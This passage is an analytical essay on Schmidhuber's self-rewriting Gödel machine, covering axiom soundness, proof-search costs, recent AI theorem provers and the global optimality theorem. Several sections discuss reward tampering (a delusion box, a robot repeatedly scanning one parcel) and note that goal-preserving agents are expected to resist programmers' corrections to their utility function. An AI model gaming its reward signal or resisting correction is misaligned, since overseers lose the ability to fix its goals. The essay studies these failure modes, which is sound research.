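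His actual replies concern the third premise. He argues that the machine doesn't need certainty about what will happen, because the programmer can simply insert the standard axioms for probability and expected reward. He adds that machine-learning researchers have proved many theorems about uncertain environments. He repeats both points in his lecture for Serious Science and concludes that a machine with a general theorem prover and appropriate axioms can do what these researchers do.

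The first reply removes the need for certainty, but the standard axioms of probability do not specify the probability of any actual event. They hold for both fair and loaded coins. They imply that two independent tosses both land heads with probability $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability of heads on one toss, but the programmer still has to supply $p$, or at least a prior over its possible values. In the lever example, the two payments were evidence only because the machine's axioms already contained 0.9, 0.1 and the equal starting weights.

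The comparison with human theorists is weaker than it looks, because their theorems are usually conditional. In a typical theorem, *if* the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the learner tries every action often enough, its estimates converge to the correct values. The theorist can publish this without claiming that any particular robot meets the conditions, and an engineer later judges whether one does. A Gödel machine needs an unconditional theorem about its own future, so the conditions have to be among its axioms or follow from them. An engineer therefore has to judge whether they hold before the machine starts. Schmidhuber remarks that people seem to deal with uncertainty in a way that differs substantially from traditional logic and expectation calculus. If so, human success in the real world is not much evidence that this calculus is enough.

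He later co-authored a more pessimistic assessment, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). It describes how the designer of a proof searcher must choose between very powerful axioms, which require "tremendous foresight from the programmer", and a search that probably takes too much computation to carry out. The paper instead proposes a system that judges a change by its observed effects.

### A valid proof of a harmful rewrite

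A delivery robot earns 1 unit per parcel and has 10,000 steps left. Its solver follows the road around a frozen pond, which takes 100 steps per parcel. A candidate rewrite would send the robot across the ice, which takes 50 steps per parcel. Installing the rewrite takes 100 steps. One environment axiom is that the ice always bears the robot's weight. The axioms also imply that no route takes fewer than 50 steps, and that if the robot does not switch now, no other rewrite can start for 1,000 steps.

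If the robot switches, it delivers $9{,}900 / 50 = 198$ parcels. If it doesn't, it delivers 10 by road in the first 1,000 steps and at most $9{,}000 / 50 = 180$ after that, for a total of at most 190. Since 198 is more than 190, the proof reaches the target theorem and `check()` starts the rewrite.

In fact the ice breaks 3,000 steps later. By then the robot has delivered 58 parcels, and it delivers no more. By road it would have delivered 100. Every line of the proof follows from the axioms. The axioms are consistent, because they describe a world that could exist, but they are not sound.

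Even a thousand stored temperature readings above freezing would have made no difference to the robot, because evidence cannot weaken an axiom that the ice *always* holds. An observation that contradicts the axioms outright is more dangerous. If a sensor reading and the other axioms together imply that the ice has broken, the proof contains a contradiction, from which the machine can derive anything, including a target theorem for whatever program is in *switchprog*. The design has no procedure for withdrawing the axiom responsible.

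Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, because a prediction with a probability below 1 can fail without contradicting anything. Suppose the ice breaks with probability $q$ at each crossing, and that a robot that falls through loses its parcel and never delivers another. The expected number of deliveries is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{198} (1-q)^k$$

For $q = 0.01$ this is about 85, so the road is better and a sound axiom system does not prove the target theorem. But an axiom that states a probability can be as false, and as harmful, as one that states a certainty. If the programmer believes that $q$ is 0.001 and writes that as an axiom, the sum is about 180, compared with at most 175 for not switching. The machine then proves that it should cross the ice, although the true expected number of deliveries is still about 85.

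### Faulty hardware

The hardware axioms describe an ideal processor. A physical one occasionally flips a bit, which could insert a false line into *proof*, or alter *switchprog* after a technique has proved it useful. If the machine executes $10^{12}$ instructions before a rewrite, and each goes wrong with probability $10^{-15}$, there is about a 0.1 percent chance of at least one error.

In a short passage on probabilistic hardware, Schmidhuber proposes extending the calculus of expected values from the environment to the hardware itself. Proof verification would then have to account for formal statements, including theorems, being at best true with some probability. He suggests that this may be the most realistic approach, but he does not work out a new target theorem or specify how probable a theorem must be before the machine acts on it.

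No fixed threshold would suit every case. If the axiom about the ice were true, the robot's proof would guarantee a gain of 8 parcels. If an error in the proof meant the new program did nothing, the robot could lose as many as 190. With an error probability of $p$, the switch is sure to be worthwhile only if $8(1-p) > 190p$, so $p$ must be below about 4 percent. In the earlier example of the lever and the long set-up phase, the proof guaranteed 80 units with almost 100 billion at stake, so $p$ would have to be less than one in a billion. The machine would also have to estimate $p$ on the hardware whose reliability is in question.

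Errors can also come from outside. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can modify it. In Schmidhuber's example hardware, the environment can affect the machine only through *x*. If heat or an intruder changes a stored record of an old input, `state2theorem` still correctly describes what the storage now contains, but the proof may then lead to false conclusions about what happened.

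### Keeping the goal

A perfect description of the world does not determine what the machine will pursue. Schmidhuber answered the worry about a "bogus" utility function by having the machine judge any change by its present utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows how much depends on using the present function.

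In one of their models, an agent chooses an action at each step $t$ and also chooses the utility function $u_{t+1}$ that it will have at the next step. Its utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and utility one step later counts for less by a factor $\gamma$. They compare three ways of calculating the value $Q$ of a choice:

$$Q^{he} = E[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{he,\pi}] \qquad Q^{ig} = E[u_t + \gamma V^{ig,\pi}] \qquad Q^{re} = E[u_t + \gamma V^{re,\pi_{t+1}}]$$

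$V$ is the value of everything that follows, and $\pi$ is the policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions. A *hedonistic* agent ($Q^{he}$) judges the future by the utility function it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent ($Q^{ig}$) uses its present utility function but predicts the future as though its policy could not change. A *realistic* agent ($Q^{re}$) also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what the modified policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, will do.

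Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program with a bug in its text interface that lets the program replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. For a hedonistic agent, this change is optimal because it yields $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \ldots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible total, whatever happens on the board. An ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make the change, or damage itself, by accident. A realistic agent does not make the change, because afterward it would no longer try to win, which has lower utility under its current function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function.

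They mention the Gödel machine as a self-modifying agent without assigning it to one of these types. The target theorem makes it the realistic type, since the present $u$ appears on both sides of the inequality and the hardware axioms predict what the new software will do. But their theorem assumes an optimal starting policy, while a Gödel machine may start with a poor solver. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that the result fails for agents of limited rationality, which can gradually drift from their original goal.

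A Gödel machine guards against drift by requiring a proof before each rewrite, but the proof is only as reliable as the machine's axioms, A. Suppose the delivery robot's axioms falsely imply that every crossing of the pond delivers exactly one parcel. The robot might then prove that it should count crossings instead of parcels, because crossings are quicker to count and the totals are the same. This mistake would be worse than choosing a bad route, because the robot would then use the new utility function to judge every later rewrite, including any proposal to return to the old one.

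### Badly chosen rewards and control of the input

A machine can also keep its goal perfectly and do something that nobody wanted. Suppose a robot has 1,000 steps left and its only reward is −1 per step. If it continues, its total will be −1,000. If a rewrite drives it off a cliff after 10 steps, its total will be −10, so the target theorem is true because −10 is higher. Adding 2 to the reward for each step reverses the decision, because the totals become 1,000 and 10. This change would make no difference if the robot's lifespan were fixed. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that a class of idealized agents likewise seek death if their rewards are negative and avoid it if their rewards are positive.

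Another difficulty is that reward is an input, and the machine's outputs can affect its inputs. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using an imaginary device they call a delusion box. The box runs a program the agent chooses on each observation before the agent receives it. An agent that maximizes reward can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

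Let $P$ be the probability, by the agent's estimate, that such a box exists, and let $\bar{r}$ be the reward that it expects if there is a box and it does not use it. Using the box is worth more than $P$. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, because the reward in a world without a box is at most 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

The threshold is two thirds for $\bar{r} = 0.5$ and about 0.91 for $\bar{r} = 0.9$. Better honest rewards raise the threshold, but an agent that is sure enough of the box will still use it as long as those rewards fall short of the maximum.

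Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that the Gödel machine would not prevent this. They give no argument there, and their own agents have unlimited computing power, but the point follows from Schmidhuber's design. A program cannot write '11' into the reward bits directly, but its outputs can cause the outside world to send '11'.

Suppose the delivery robot receives its unit of reward when a scanner at the customer's door reads a parcel. If a rewrite makes the robot hold one parcel in front of the scanner and get a reading every two steps, it earns 4,950 units in 9,900 steps. Crossing the ice would earn at most 198. The proof that this rewrite earns more needs no false axiom, and the utility function stays the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their result, which does not rule out a chess agent tampering with the chessboard program to receive high reward without winning.

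Protecting the goal can make matters worse here. A programmer who notices the scanner trick will want to replace the utility function. The replacement would lower the robot's utility by thousands of units as measured by the present function, so the condition that blocks a bogus function also blocks a corrected one. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist such corrections.

One remedy is a goal that the machine cannot satisfy by controlling its input. Ring and Orseau favour an agent whose utility comes from ruling out possible environments. Such an agent has little use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world behind it from observations it has programmed itself. For the delivery robot, $u(s, Env)$ depends on the state of the environment as well as the robot's own state, so the programmer could define utility as the number of parcels in customers' hands. Repeated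 scans of one parcel would then add nothing. But the robot cannot observe $Env$ directly, so A must contain axioms that connect scans with deliveries. If one of them is that every scan is a new delivery, the robot can again prove that it should hold its parcel up to the scanner.

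## How proofs are searched for and what the search costs

Even with sound axioms and a well-chosen goal, a Gödel machine keeps its first solver until its proof searcher proves a target theorem. For the initial code, Schmidhuber proposes Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS) and proves a bound on its search time. BIOPS adapts a method that the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973.

### Levin's universal search

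Levin's method applies when answers are hard to find but easy to check. Factorising a large number is an example, since multiplying two proposed factors shows whether they are correct. The method runs every possible program at once and stops when one outputs an answer that passes the test. It cannot give equal time to infinitely many programs, so a program $p$ that is $l(p)$ bits long gets a fraction $2^{-l(p)}$ of the total time. If $p$ alone would find and check the answer in 1,000 steps, the whole search takes at most $2^{l(p)} \cdot 1{,}000$ steps.

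In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) describes a variant with a simpler schedule. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on, which gives the sequence 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4. Program 10 therefore runs once every 1,024 steps. If it is the best factorising program in existence, the search takes about 1,024 times as long as that program would alone, whatever the size of the number. This makes the search asymptotically optimal, even though it contains no knowledge about factorising.

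### Bias-Optimal Proof Search

BIOPS runs proof techniques instead of arbitrary programs, and an answer must pass `check()`. Before the search starts, each technique $w$ has a probability $P(w)$, which Schmidhuber calls the initial bias. If the language has $K$ instructions and $w$ is $l(w)$ instructions long, a simple choice is $P(w) = K^{-l(w)}$. If $K = 64$, a one-instruction technique has probability 1/64, and each further instruction divides the probability by 64.

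The search proceeds in phases numbered $i = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ In phase $i$, BIOPS takes every technique with $P(w) \geq 2^{-i}$ and runs it until it halts, makes an error or has used $2^i P(w)$ steps. It then undoes whatever the technique wrote in the scratch area. With 64 instructions, nothing runs in the first five phases. After that, the limits on steps grow as follows:

| Phase | 1 instruction | 2 instructions | 5 instructions |
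|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | not run | not run |
| 12 | 64 | 1 | not run |
| 30 | 16.8 million | 262,144 | 1 |
| 40 | 17.2 billion | 268 million | 1,024 |

Every technique starts again from the beginning in each phase. Each phase has twice the budget of the one before, which limits the waste, because about half of the total budget belongs to the latest phase. A technique can read the machine's inputs, which may change between phases, so it may produce a different proof in phase 40 than in phase 39. Schmidhuber presents this as the new element, since earlier practical versions of Levin's search worked on tasks whose inputs stayed fixed.

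The techniques are self-delimiting, meaning that each one's code determines where it ends, so no technique is the beginning of another. Their probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, and phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps.

Now let $w$ be a technique that produces a proof of difficulty $k$ within $f(k)$ steps, whenever it starts. It succeeds at the latest in the first phase with $2^i P(w) \geq f(k)$. One phase earlier the limit was still too low, so $2^{i-1} P(w) < f(k)$, and therefore $2^i < 2f(k)/P(w)$. All the phases up to $i$ together take at most $2 + 4 + \ldots + 2^i$ steps, which is less than $2^{i+1}$. Hence

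$$\text{total steps} < \frac{4}{P(w)} \cdot f(k)$$

Undoing the changes at most roughly doubles the time. Since $P(w)$ does not depend on $k$, the total time is $O(f(k))$, and Schmidhuber calls the search O()-optimal.

He also uses a criterion that accounts for the probabilities. A searcher is *n-bias-optimal* if, within any total time $T$, it solves every problem that has a solution $p$ whose creation and testing take at most $P(p) \cdot T/n$ steps. With $T = 10^{12}$ and a solution of probability $10^{-9}$, an ideal searcher ($n = 1$) is sure to succeed if creating and testing the solution takes at most 1,000 steps. For $n = 8$, the limit is 125 steps. BIOPS is near-bias-optimal, so it never spends much more time on a technique than the technique's probability times the total search time.

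### What the constant amounts to

For a technique of five instructions, $1/P(w)$ is $64^5$, or about $10^9$. If the technique needs 1,000 steps, a computer that executes $10^{15}$ steps per second finds it within about four milliseconds. For a technique of twenty instructions, $1/P(w)$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$. Even if that technique runs for a single step, the same computer takes about $4 \times 10^{13}$ years to reach it, some 3,000 times the age of the universe. A real search would finish sooner, because many techniques would crash at once and leave part of their share unused, but even a millionth of this time is about 40 million years.

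In 100 years at this speed, a machine would be guaranteed to find a technique that needs 1,000 steps only if the technique had no more than 11 instructions. A computer a million times as fast would raise the limit to 14.

Short techniques can write long proofs, however. In the first section's example, a counter holds 7 at step 1 and gains 1 at every step. A proof that it holds 1,007 at step 1,001 applies modus ponens 1,000 times. A brute-force searcher with two choices per line might have to search $2^{1000}$ sequences, or about $10^{301}$. If a loop of eight instructions can write the same proof in 10,000 steps, BIOPS finds it within about three hours. The search time depends on the shortest fast description of the proof, so BIOPS finds repetitive proofs quickly but is slow to find proofs that need a new idea every few lines.

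The programmer can also shorten the search beforehand by building in human knowledge. Adding one instruction that replaces ten would shorten a technique from 20 instructions to 11 and cut the constant by a factor of about $10^{16}$. Schmidhuber ends his report by asking which generally useful theorems the programmer should add as axioms so that the initial searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he similarly expected a practical machine to require a thoughtful choice of axioms and searcher.

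The theorem about BIOPS gives little reassurance here, because it covers one technique that works for a whole series of proofs of growing difficulty, while a Gödel machine needs one particular proof for its first rewrite. Any method that finds that proof at all is within some constant factor of the fastest method, so only the size of that factor matters.

### Hutter's fixed searchers

The two general problem solvers closest to the Gödel machine also search for proofs, but nothing can change their searchers. One of them, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, takes a formal specification of a problem and an input $x$, and runs three routines side by side. One routine gets 10 percent of the time, writes out all proofs in order of length, and keeps every program $p$ that provably meets the specification within a provable time bound $t_p$. Another 10 percent goes to calculating these bounds for the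 input $x$. The remaining 80 percent goes to running whichever program currently has the lowest bound. For every such program $p$, Hutter proves that

$$T(x) \leq c_p + 5\,t_p(x) + d_p\,b_p(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the total time that HSEARCH takes, $b_p(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound, and the constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on $x$. His example is multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices. A known method takes time proportional to $n^{2.81}$, and nobody knew whether $n^2 \log n$ was possible. If it is, and a proof exists, then on large enough matrices HSEARCH takes about five times as long as that undiscovered method.

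The difficulty is $c_p$, the number of steps needed to reach the proof. For a proof of $L$ bits, it is on the order of $40 \cdot 2^{L+1} \cdot L^2$. A proof of 1,000 bits, only 125 characters of text, takes about $10^{309}$ steps. Hutter could lower the factor of 5 only to slightly above 4. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) cites a personal communication from Hutter that the factor can come arbitrarily close to 1, but the additive constant may still be huge.

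AIXI(t,l), the solver in the earlier lever example, applies a similar idea to an agent that acts in an environment. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) presented it before HSEARCH. AIXI(t,l) considers programs of at most $l$ bits that use at most $t$ steps per turn and provably never overestimate their own future reward, and it follows the one with the highest estimate. It excludes any program that lacks such a proof, even one that acts well. By a theorem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, its estimate is always at least as high as that of any single program that meets these conditions.

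During the set-up, AIXI(t,l) checks every string of $L$ bits to see whether it is such a proof. Each check takes on the order of $L^2$ steps, so by Hutter's analysis the set-up takes about $L^2 \cdot 2^L$ steps, while Schmidhuber gives $L \cdot 2^L$. For $L = 30$, the value used in the lever example, Hutter's formula gives 966 billion steps, which is longer than the machine's lifetime, and Schmidhuber's gives 32 billion. Each later turn takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. With programs of up to 100 bits, about a dozen characters, the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$. Hutter expected a direct implementation to be possible, at best, in toy environments.

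### Whether self-reference removes the constant

Schmidhuber lets a Gödel machine replace its prover, while HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l) keep theirs permanently, along with the resulting slowdowns. A Gödel machine also needs to prove only what is relevant to its utility, whereas HSEARCH looks for programs that are correct for every input, even when the user wants a single answer.

A fixed search can still run better search procedures, because, as Hutter points out, the 1 2 1 3 timetable runs all programs. But if such a procedure is program 100, it will only ever get one step in $2^{100}$, whereas a Gödel machine could give it all the computing time.

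This advantage begins only with the first rewrite, which the initial searcher has to find at its original speed. Schmidhuber writes that the restrictions of O()-optimality need not matter once the machine has found and executed a useful rewrite "after some initial fraction" of its lifetime. His theorems don't guarantee that this fraction is less than one. If the shortest useful technique has 20 instructions, the machine above will almost certainly reach the end of its 100 years before finding it, and so will not benefit from being able to rewrite its searcher.

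A modest first rewrite would not help much either. Schmidhuber expects improvements such as doubling the searcher's speed to be easy to prove, but reaching techniques that are one instruction longer requires a 64-fold speedup, or six doublings. To remove a factor of $10^{36}$, a rewrite would have to change $P$ itself using knowledge about which techniques tend to work, and the machine would have to prove that using this knowledge is worthwhile.

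Later rewrites can take less search time if the first one leaves the proof searcher intact. BIOPS can then use the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), which permanently stores each successful technique so that later techniques can call it or copy and edit it. Half of the search time for the next theorem goes to techniques that begin with the most recent successful one, and the other half goes to fresh techniques. If the next proof needs the old 20-instruction technique plus three more instructions, the half that extends old code has to cover only $64^3$, or about 262,000, continuations. A search from scratch would have to cover $64^{23}$, or more than $10^{41}$, sequences. If the old technique is useless, little time is lost, because OOPS remains 8-bias-optimal.

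Schmidhuber tested OOPS on 60 tasks in a row, none of which involved proofs. It first learned to write $k$ ones followed by $k$ twos, for $k$ up to 30, in about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days it found a program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, that solved every case up to 30 disks, the last of which needs more than a billion moves. OOPS made this search about 1,000 times faster by reusing its earlier program to change the probabilities of the instructions that followed. The experiment shows that reuse can work when easy tasks prepare for hard ones, but a Gödel machine's first target theorem has no earlier success to build on.

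### Is theorem proving too hard?

Even if all of these theorems hold, the machine may still fail in practice. A partial proof is useless, however good the rewrite it supports. The most important rewrites, such as a better learning algorithm, probably need the longest proofs, and the time needed to find a proof technique grows exponentially with the technique's length. If the machine devotes half its time to a search that never succeeds, its original solver permanently runs at half speed, so it does worse than an ordinary program that runs the same solver full time and cannot rewrite itself.

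Some object that theorem proving is very hard and that AI systems could not prove nontrivial theorems without human help at crucial points. Schmidhuber replies that more and more important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, depend heavily on automated search. He adds that traditional provers do not use the Gödel machine's proof techniques or its O()-optimal search, and that humans face the same fundamental limitations when a proof is hard to find.

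The four colour theorem is a weak example of automated proof search, because Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised the strategy of the 1976 proof themselves and used a computer to work through a long list of cases. O()-optimality ignores constant factors, and Schmidhuber himself calls the notation "sometimes quite misleading". Humans may face the same limits on what is provable and still search far more efficiently, because a mathematician has learned over years which steps tend to work, while BIOPS starts with probabilities that depend only on length.

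### What AI provers changed in 2025 and 2026

Training can give a machine some of that experience. If a trained model assigns each correct instruction a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/64, $1/P$ for a technique of twenty instructions falls from $10^{36}$ to about a million. The design allows for such a model, since Schmidhuber notes that BIOPS is only one possible initial searcher. The model affects how long the search takes but not whether the proofs are valid, because the special instructions for building proofs keep invalid steps out.

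In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition conditions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former Olympiad winners graded them. A Gödel machine cannot use such proofs because it needs every step in a formal language. The closest current equivalent to that formal language is Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs line by line.

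By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing research mathematics with Lean proofs attached, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the open question of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said an unreleased model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). On October 6, the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

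The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, adds that nearly all the results came from one AI agent responding to one prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. That is a large sum for a proof, but a blind search would cost far more.

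How certain these results are depends on how they were checked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. The others depend on human readers, who soon found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two, and that the company revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A Gödel machine would have to ignore every result without a formal proof, however likely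 it is to be true.

A Lean proof also guarantees less than readers may assume. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In late October, OpenAI also said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. Outsiders could not check this claim because OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

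Some provers now also change the way they search. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its own prompts, tools and procedure for finding Lean proofs, but not the checker. After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1 percent of 244 test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for the first agent. A system with a procedure designed by people had reached 99.2 percent on the same benchmark. The agents had to prove their answers in Lean, but not that they were better than their parents. Selection instead favoured agents with high test scores, and success on the separate test problems did not rise steadily.

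### Proving theorems about one's own future

A prover such as OpenAI's receives a problem and looks for a proof. A Gödel machine must also generate the program that its theorem is about, and the theorem concerns its own future reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine must prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its only reward is $1/t$, where $t$ is the time it takes to produce and verify a proof. The machine's solver looks for a proof about prime numbers, while its proof searcher looks for a proof that some rewrite would make the solver finish sooner.

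If the rewrite makes the solver check the same candidates in the same order twice as fast, the target theorem may have a short proof. The new solver finishes sooner whenever $t$ is long enough to make up for the installation time, so the machine only has to prove that success isn't imminent. A rewrite that installs a trained model is harder to justify, because even if the model has done well on thousands of other conjectures, that doesn't prove it will do well on Goldbach's. A proof that it raises the expected value of $1/t$ would need axioms about how performance on one conjecture relates to performance on another, which nobody knows how to write with confidence.

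Even when a theorem about software is easy to state, its proof can be very long. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to the hardware. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. The code has about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000. The proof took about 20 person-years, including developing the tools.

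At that ratio, a rewrite of 1,000 lines would need 23,000 lines of proof. If a technique of only 230 instructions could generate that proof, $1/P$ for BIOPS would be $64^{230}$, or about $10^{415}$. If a model gave each correct instruction a probability of 1/2, $1/P$ would still be $2^{230}$, or about $10^{69}$.

People and current AI provers avoid such numbers by proving intermediate results, or lemmas, and checking each one before going on. If the 230 instructions fall into 23 lemmas of ten instructions each, and the model can recognise the right lemmas, the search needs only about $23 \cdot 2^{10}$, or 24,000, attempts, because the attempts for each lemma are added instead of multiplied. BIOPS cannot carry lemmas from one proof technique to the next, since it clears the proof before each test, and OOPS stores a technique only after that technique has proved a complete target theorem. A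 practical Gödel machine would therefore need a searcher that keeps useful lemmas as it finds them.

The proof for seL4 shows that the code meets its specification, but not that using this kernel would earn more reward than using another. Proving a target theorem may require something comparable to the seL4 proof for the new software, a bound on what the old software would have achieved, and an argument about the environment. Hutter concedes that his theorem about HSEARCH "does not help at all" for poorly specified problems, and an agent's future in the world is usually such a problem. AI provers are most likely to help with rewrites that save time without changing behaviour. The old code then serves as the specification, and the machine has to prove only that the new code gives the same outputs in fewer steps and that the time saved justifies installing it.

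## The global optimality theorem and what it guarantees

When the search does succeed, the machine replaces its software because of a single proved inequality. Schmidhuber asked whether this makes the design greedy. A greedy method takes any immediate improvement, and can end up worse off than a method that waits for a better one. He answers with Theorem 4.1, the global optimality theorem, which has three premises:

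1. The utility function $u$ is formalizable, meaning that the programmer can write it in the language of A.
2. A is consistent.
3. The machine changed its software by running a *switchprog* for which it had proved a target theorem.

The conclusion is that starting this *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later.

The proof is one paragraph long and depends on what "continue unchanged" means. If *switchbit* is 0 at $t_1$, the old software keeps running and searching, and `check()` will start any later program that gets a proof. Let $k$ be the step at which the next rewrite would start, and $U_k$ the reward from then on. The expected reward from continuing is

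$$C = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t_1}^{k-1} r(\tau) + U_k\right]$$

If no other rewrite ever comes, $k = T+1$ and $U_k = 0$. Let $W$ be the expected reward from switching, so the target theorem is $W > C$. This compares the present *switchprog* with everything the searcher would find later, without listing any of it, because a much better program due soon makes $C$ larger. Schmidhuber concludes that if the present *switchprog* were not the "best", a consistent A could not prove $W > C$.

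The premise about $u$ only ensures that A can express the statement $W > C$, and it excludes very few goals. The machine's finite lifetime also matters, because in an endless life, 1 unit per step and 2 units per step would both add up to infinity, so neither total would be larger.

### A choice with 900 steps left

Suppose a machine has 900 steps left and its solver earns 1 unit per step. The proof searcher has just found a rewrite that would earn 1.2 units per step. If the search continues, it will find only one more rewrite, 50 steps later, which earns 2 units per step. Installation takes no time. The machine can install the 1.2-unit solver with the program *drop*, which deletes the proof searcher, or with the program *keep*, which leaves it running.

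| Choice | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Never rewrite | 900 × 1 | 900 |
| Run *drop* now | 900 × 1.2 | 1,080 |
| Wait | 50 × 1 + 850 × 2 | 1,750 |
| Run *keep* now | 50 × 1.2 + 850 × 2 | 1,760 |

A greedy machine would run *drop* because 1,080 is greater than 900. The target theorem for *drop* is false because 1,080 is less than 1,750, while the target theorem for *keep* is true because 1,760 is greater than 1,750.

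The table takes as given what the search will find, but the machine doesn't have that information. To prove a target theorem for *drop*, it would need an upper bound on what further search could yield. Suppose its axioms imply that no program earns more than $c$ units per step and that no other rewrite can start for $d$ steps. Waiting then yields at most $d + c(900 - d)$, which is less than 1,080 only if $d$ is above 180 when $c = 1.25$, or above 720 when $c = 2$. Without any such bound, the machine cannot prove that it should give up the searcher, even if the search would in fact find nothing.

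Separate bounds on switching and waiting do not help with *keep*, because switching earns only 1,080 in the worst case, where the search finds nothing afterward, while waiting earns 1,750 or more in the best case. The proof has to compare the two futures together and show that the new software finds whatever the old software would find, while earning 0.2 units more per step in the meantime.

This is harder than it looks, because the second rewrite will need a different proof after the switch. The old software would have to prove that a solver earning 2 units per step beats one earning 1, while the new software would have to prove that it beats one earning 1.2. If the new proof takes $d$ steps longer to find, running *keep* yields $1{,}760 - 0.8d$ units, so a delay of 13 steps makes the target theorem false.

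### What "global" is relative to

In the abstract of his report, Schmidhuber writes that a rewrite is globally optimal, with "no local maxima!", because the code first had to prove that it is not useful to continue searching for alternatives. This claim is too strong, because in the example the machine may run *keep* even though continuing the search afterwards is worth 680 units. The machine only has to prove that switching is at least as good as searching from the old software.

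Elsewhere in the report, Schmidhuber qualifies the claim. The present *switchprog* is the best "relative to the given resource limitations and initial proof search strategy", and the theorem holds for whichever initial searcher the programmer chooses.

A second machine shows why this qualification matters. It has the same solver, axioms and goal, but its searcher tests proof techniques in a different order and would need 2,000 steps to reach the 2-unit rewrite. Only 900 steps remain, so waiting can bring nothing better than a later switch to 1.2 units per step, which makes the target theorem for *drop* true. If the machine proves that theorem, it deletes its searcher and earns 1,080 units. Theorem 4.1 certifies both this decision and the first machine's, which earns 1,760 units, as globally optimal.

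A worse searcher therefore lowers the standard that a rewrite has to meet. The second machine ends at a local maximum in the ordinary sense, a solution that is better than everything within reach but not better than everything that exists. In his 2006 survey, Schmidhuber extends global optimality to rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. The extension is correct in his sense of the term, but the searcher may still have had something good left to find.

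The utility function and the axioms also affect which rewrites a machine accepts. If the utility function counted only the next 40 steps, *drop* would be worth 48 units and waiting would be worth 40, so even the first machine could accept *drop*. A machine whose axioms are too weak to prove anything about the 2-unit rewrite is in the same position as one with a slow searcher.

The theorem also applies only to rewrites the machine has accepted. A machine with no axioms has a consistent A but never proves a target theorem. It earns 900 units and never makes a rewrite that violates Theorem 4.1.

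### From a proof to a true comparison

The last step of Schmidhuber's proof goes from "A proves $W > C$" to "$W > C$". The consistency of A guarantees only that A does not also prove the opposite, so it does not justify this step in general.

The consistent but unsound system from the first section provides a counterexample. It consists of Peano arithmetic and the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. We add true axioms describing a machine that has 900 steps left and earns 1 unit per step. The machine can buy a ticket for 100 units that pays 1,000 units before the machine's life ends if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. We also assume that buying the ticket is the only possible rewrite, the offer is open only now, and nothing else in A rules out the payment.

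A proves that buying the ticket yields $900 - 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}800$ units, so the machine buys it. The ticket never pays, and the machine ends with 800 units instead of 900. All three premises of Theorem 4.1 hold, but its conclusion is false. No programmer would add this axiom on purpose, but a false axiom about the environment, such as the one about the ice, has the same effect.

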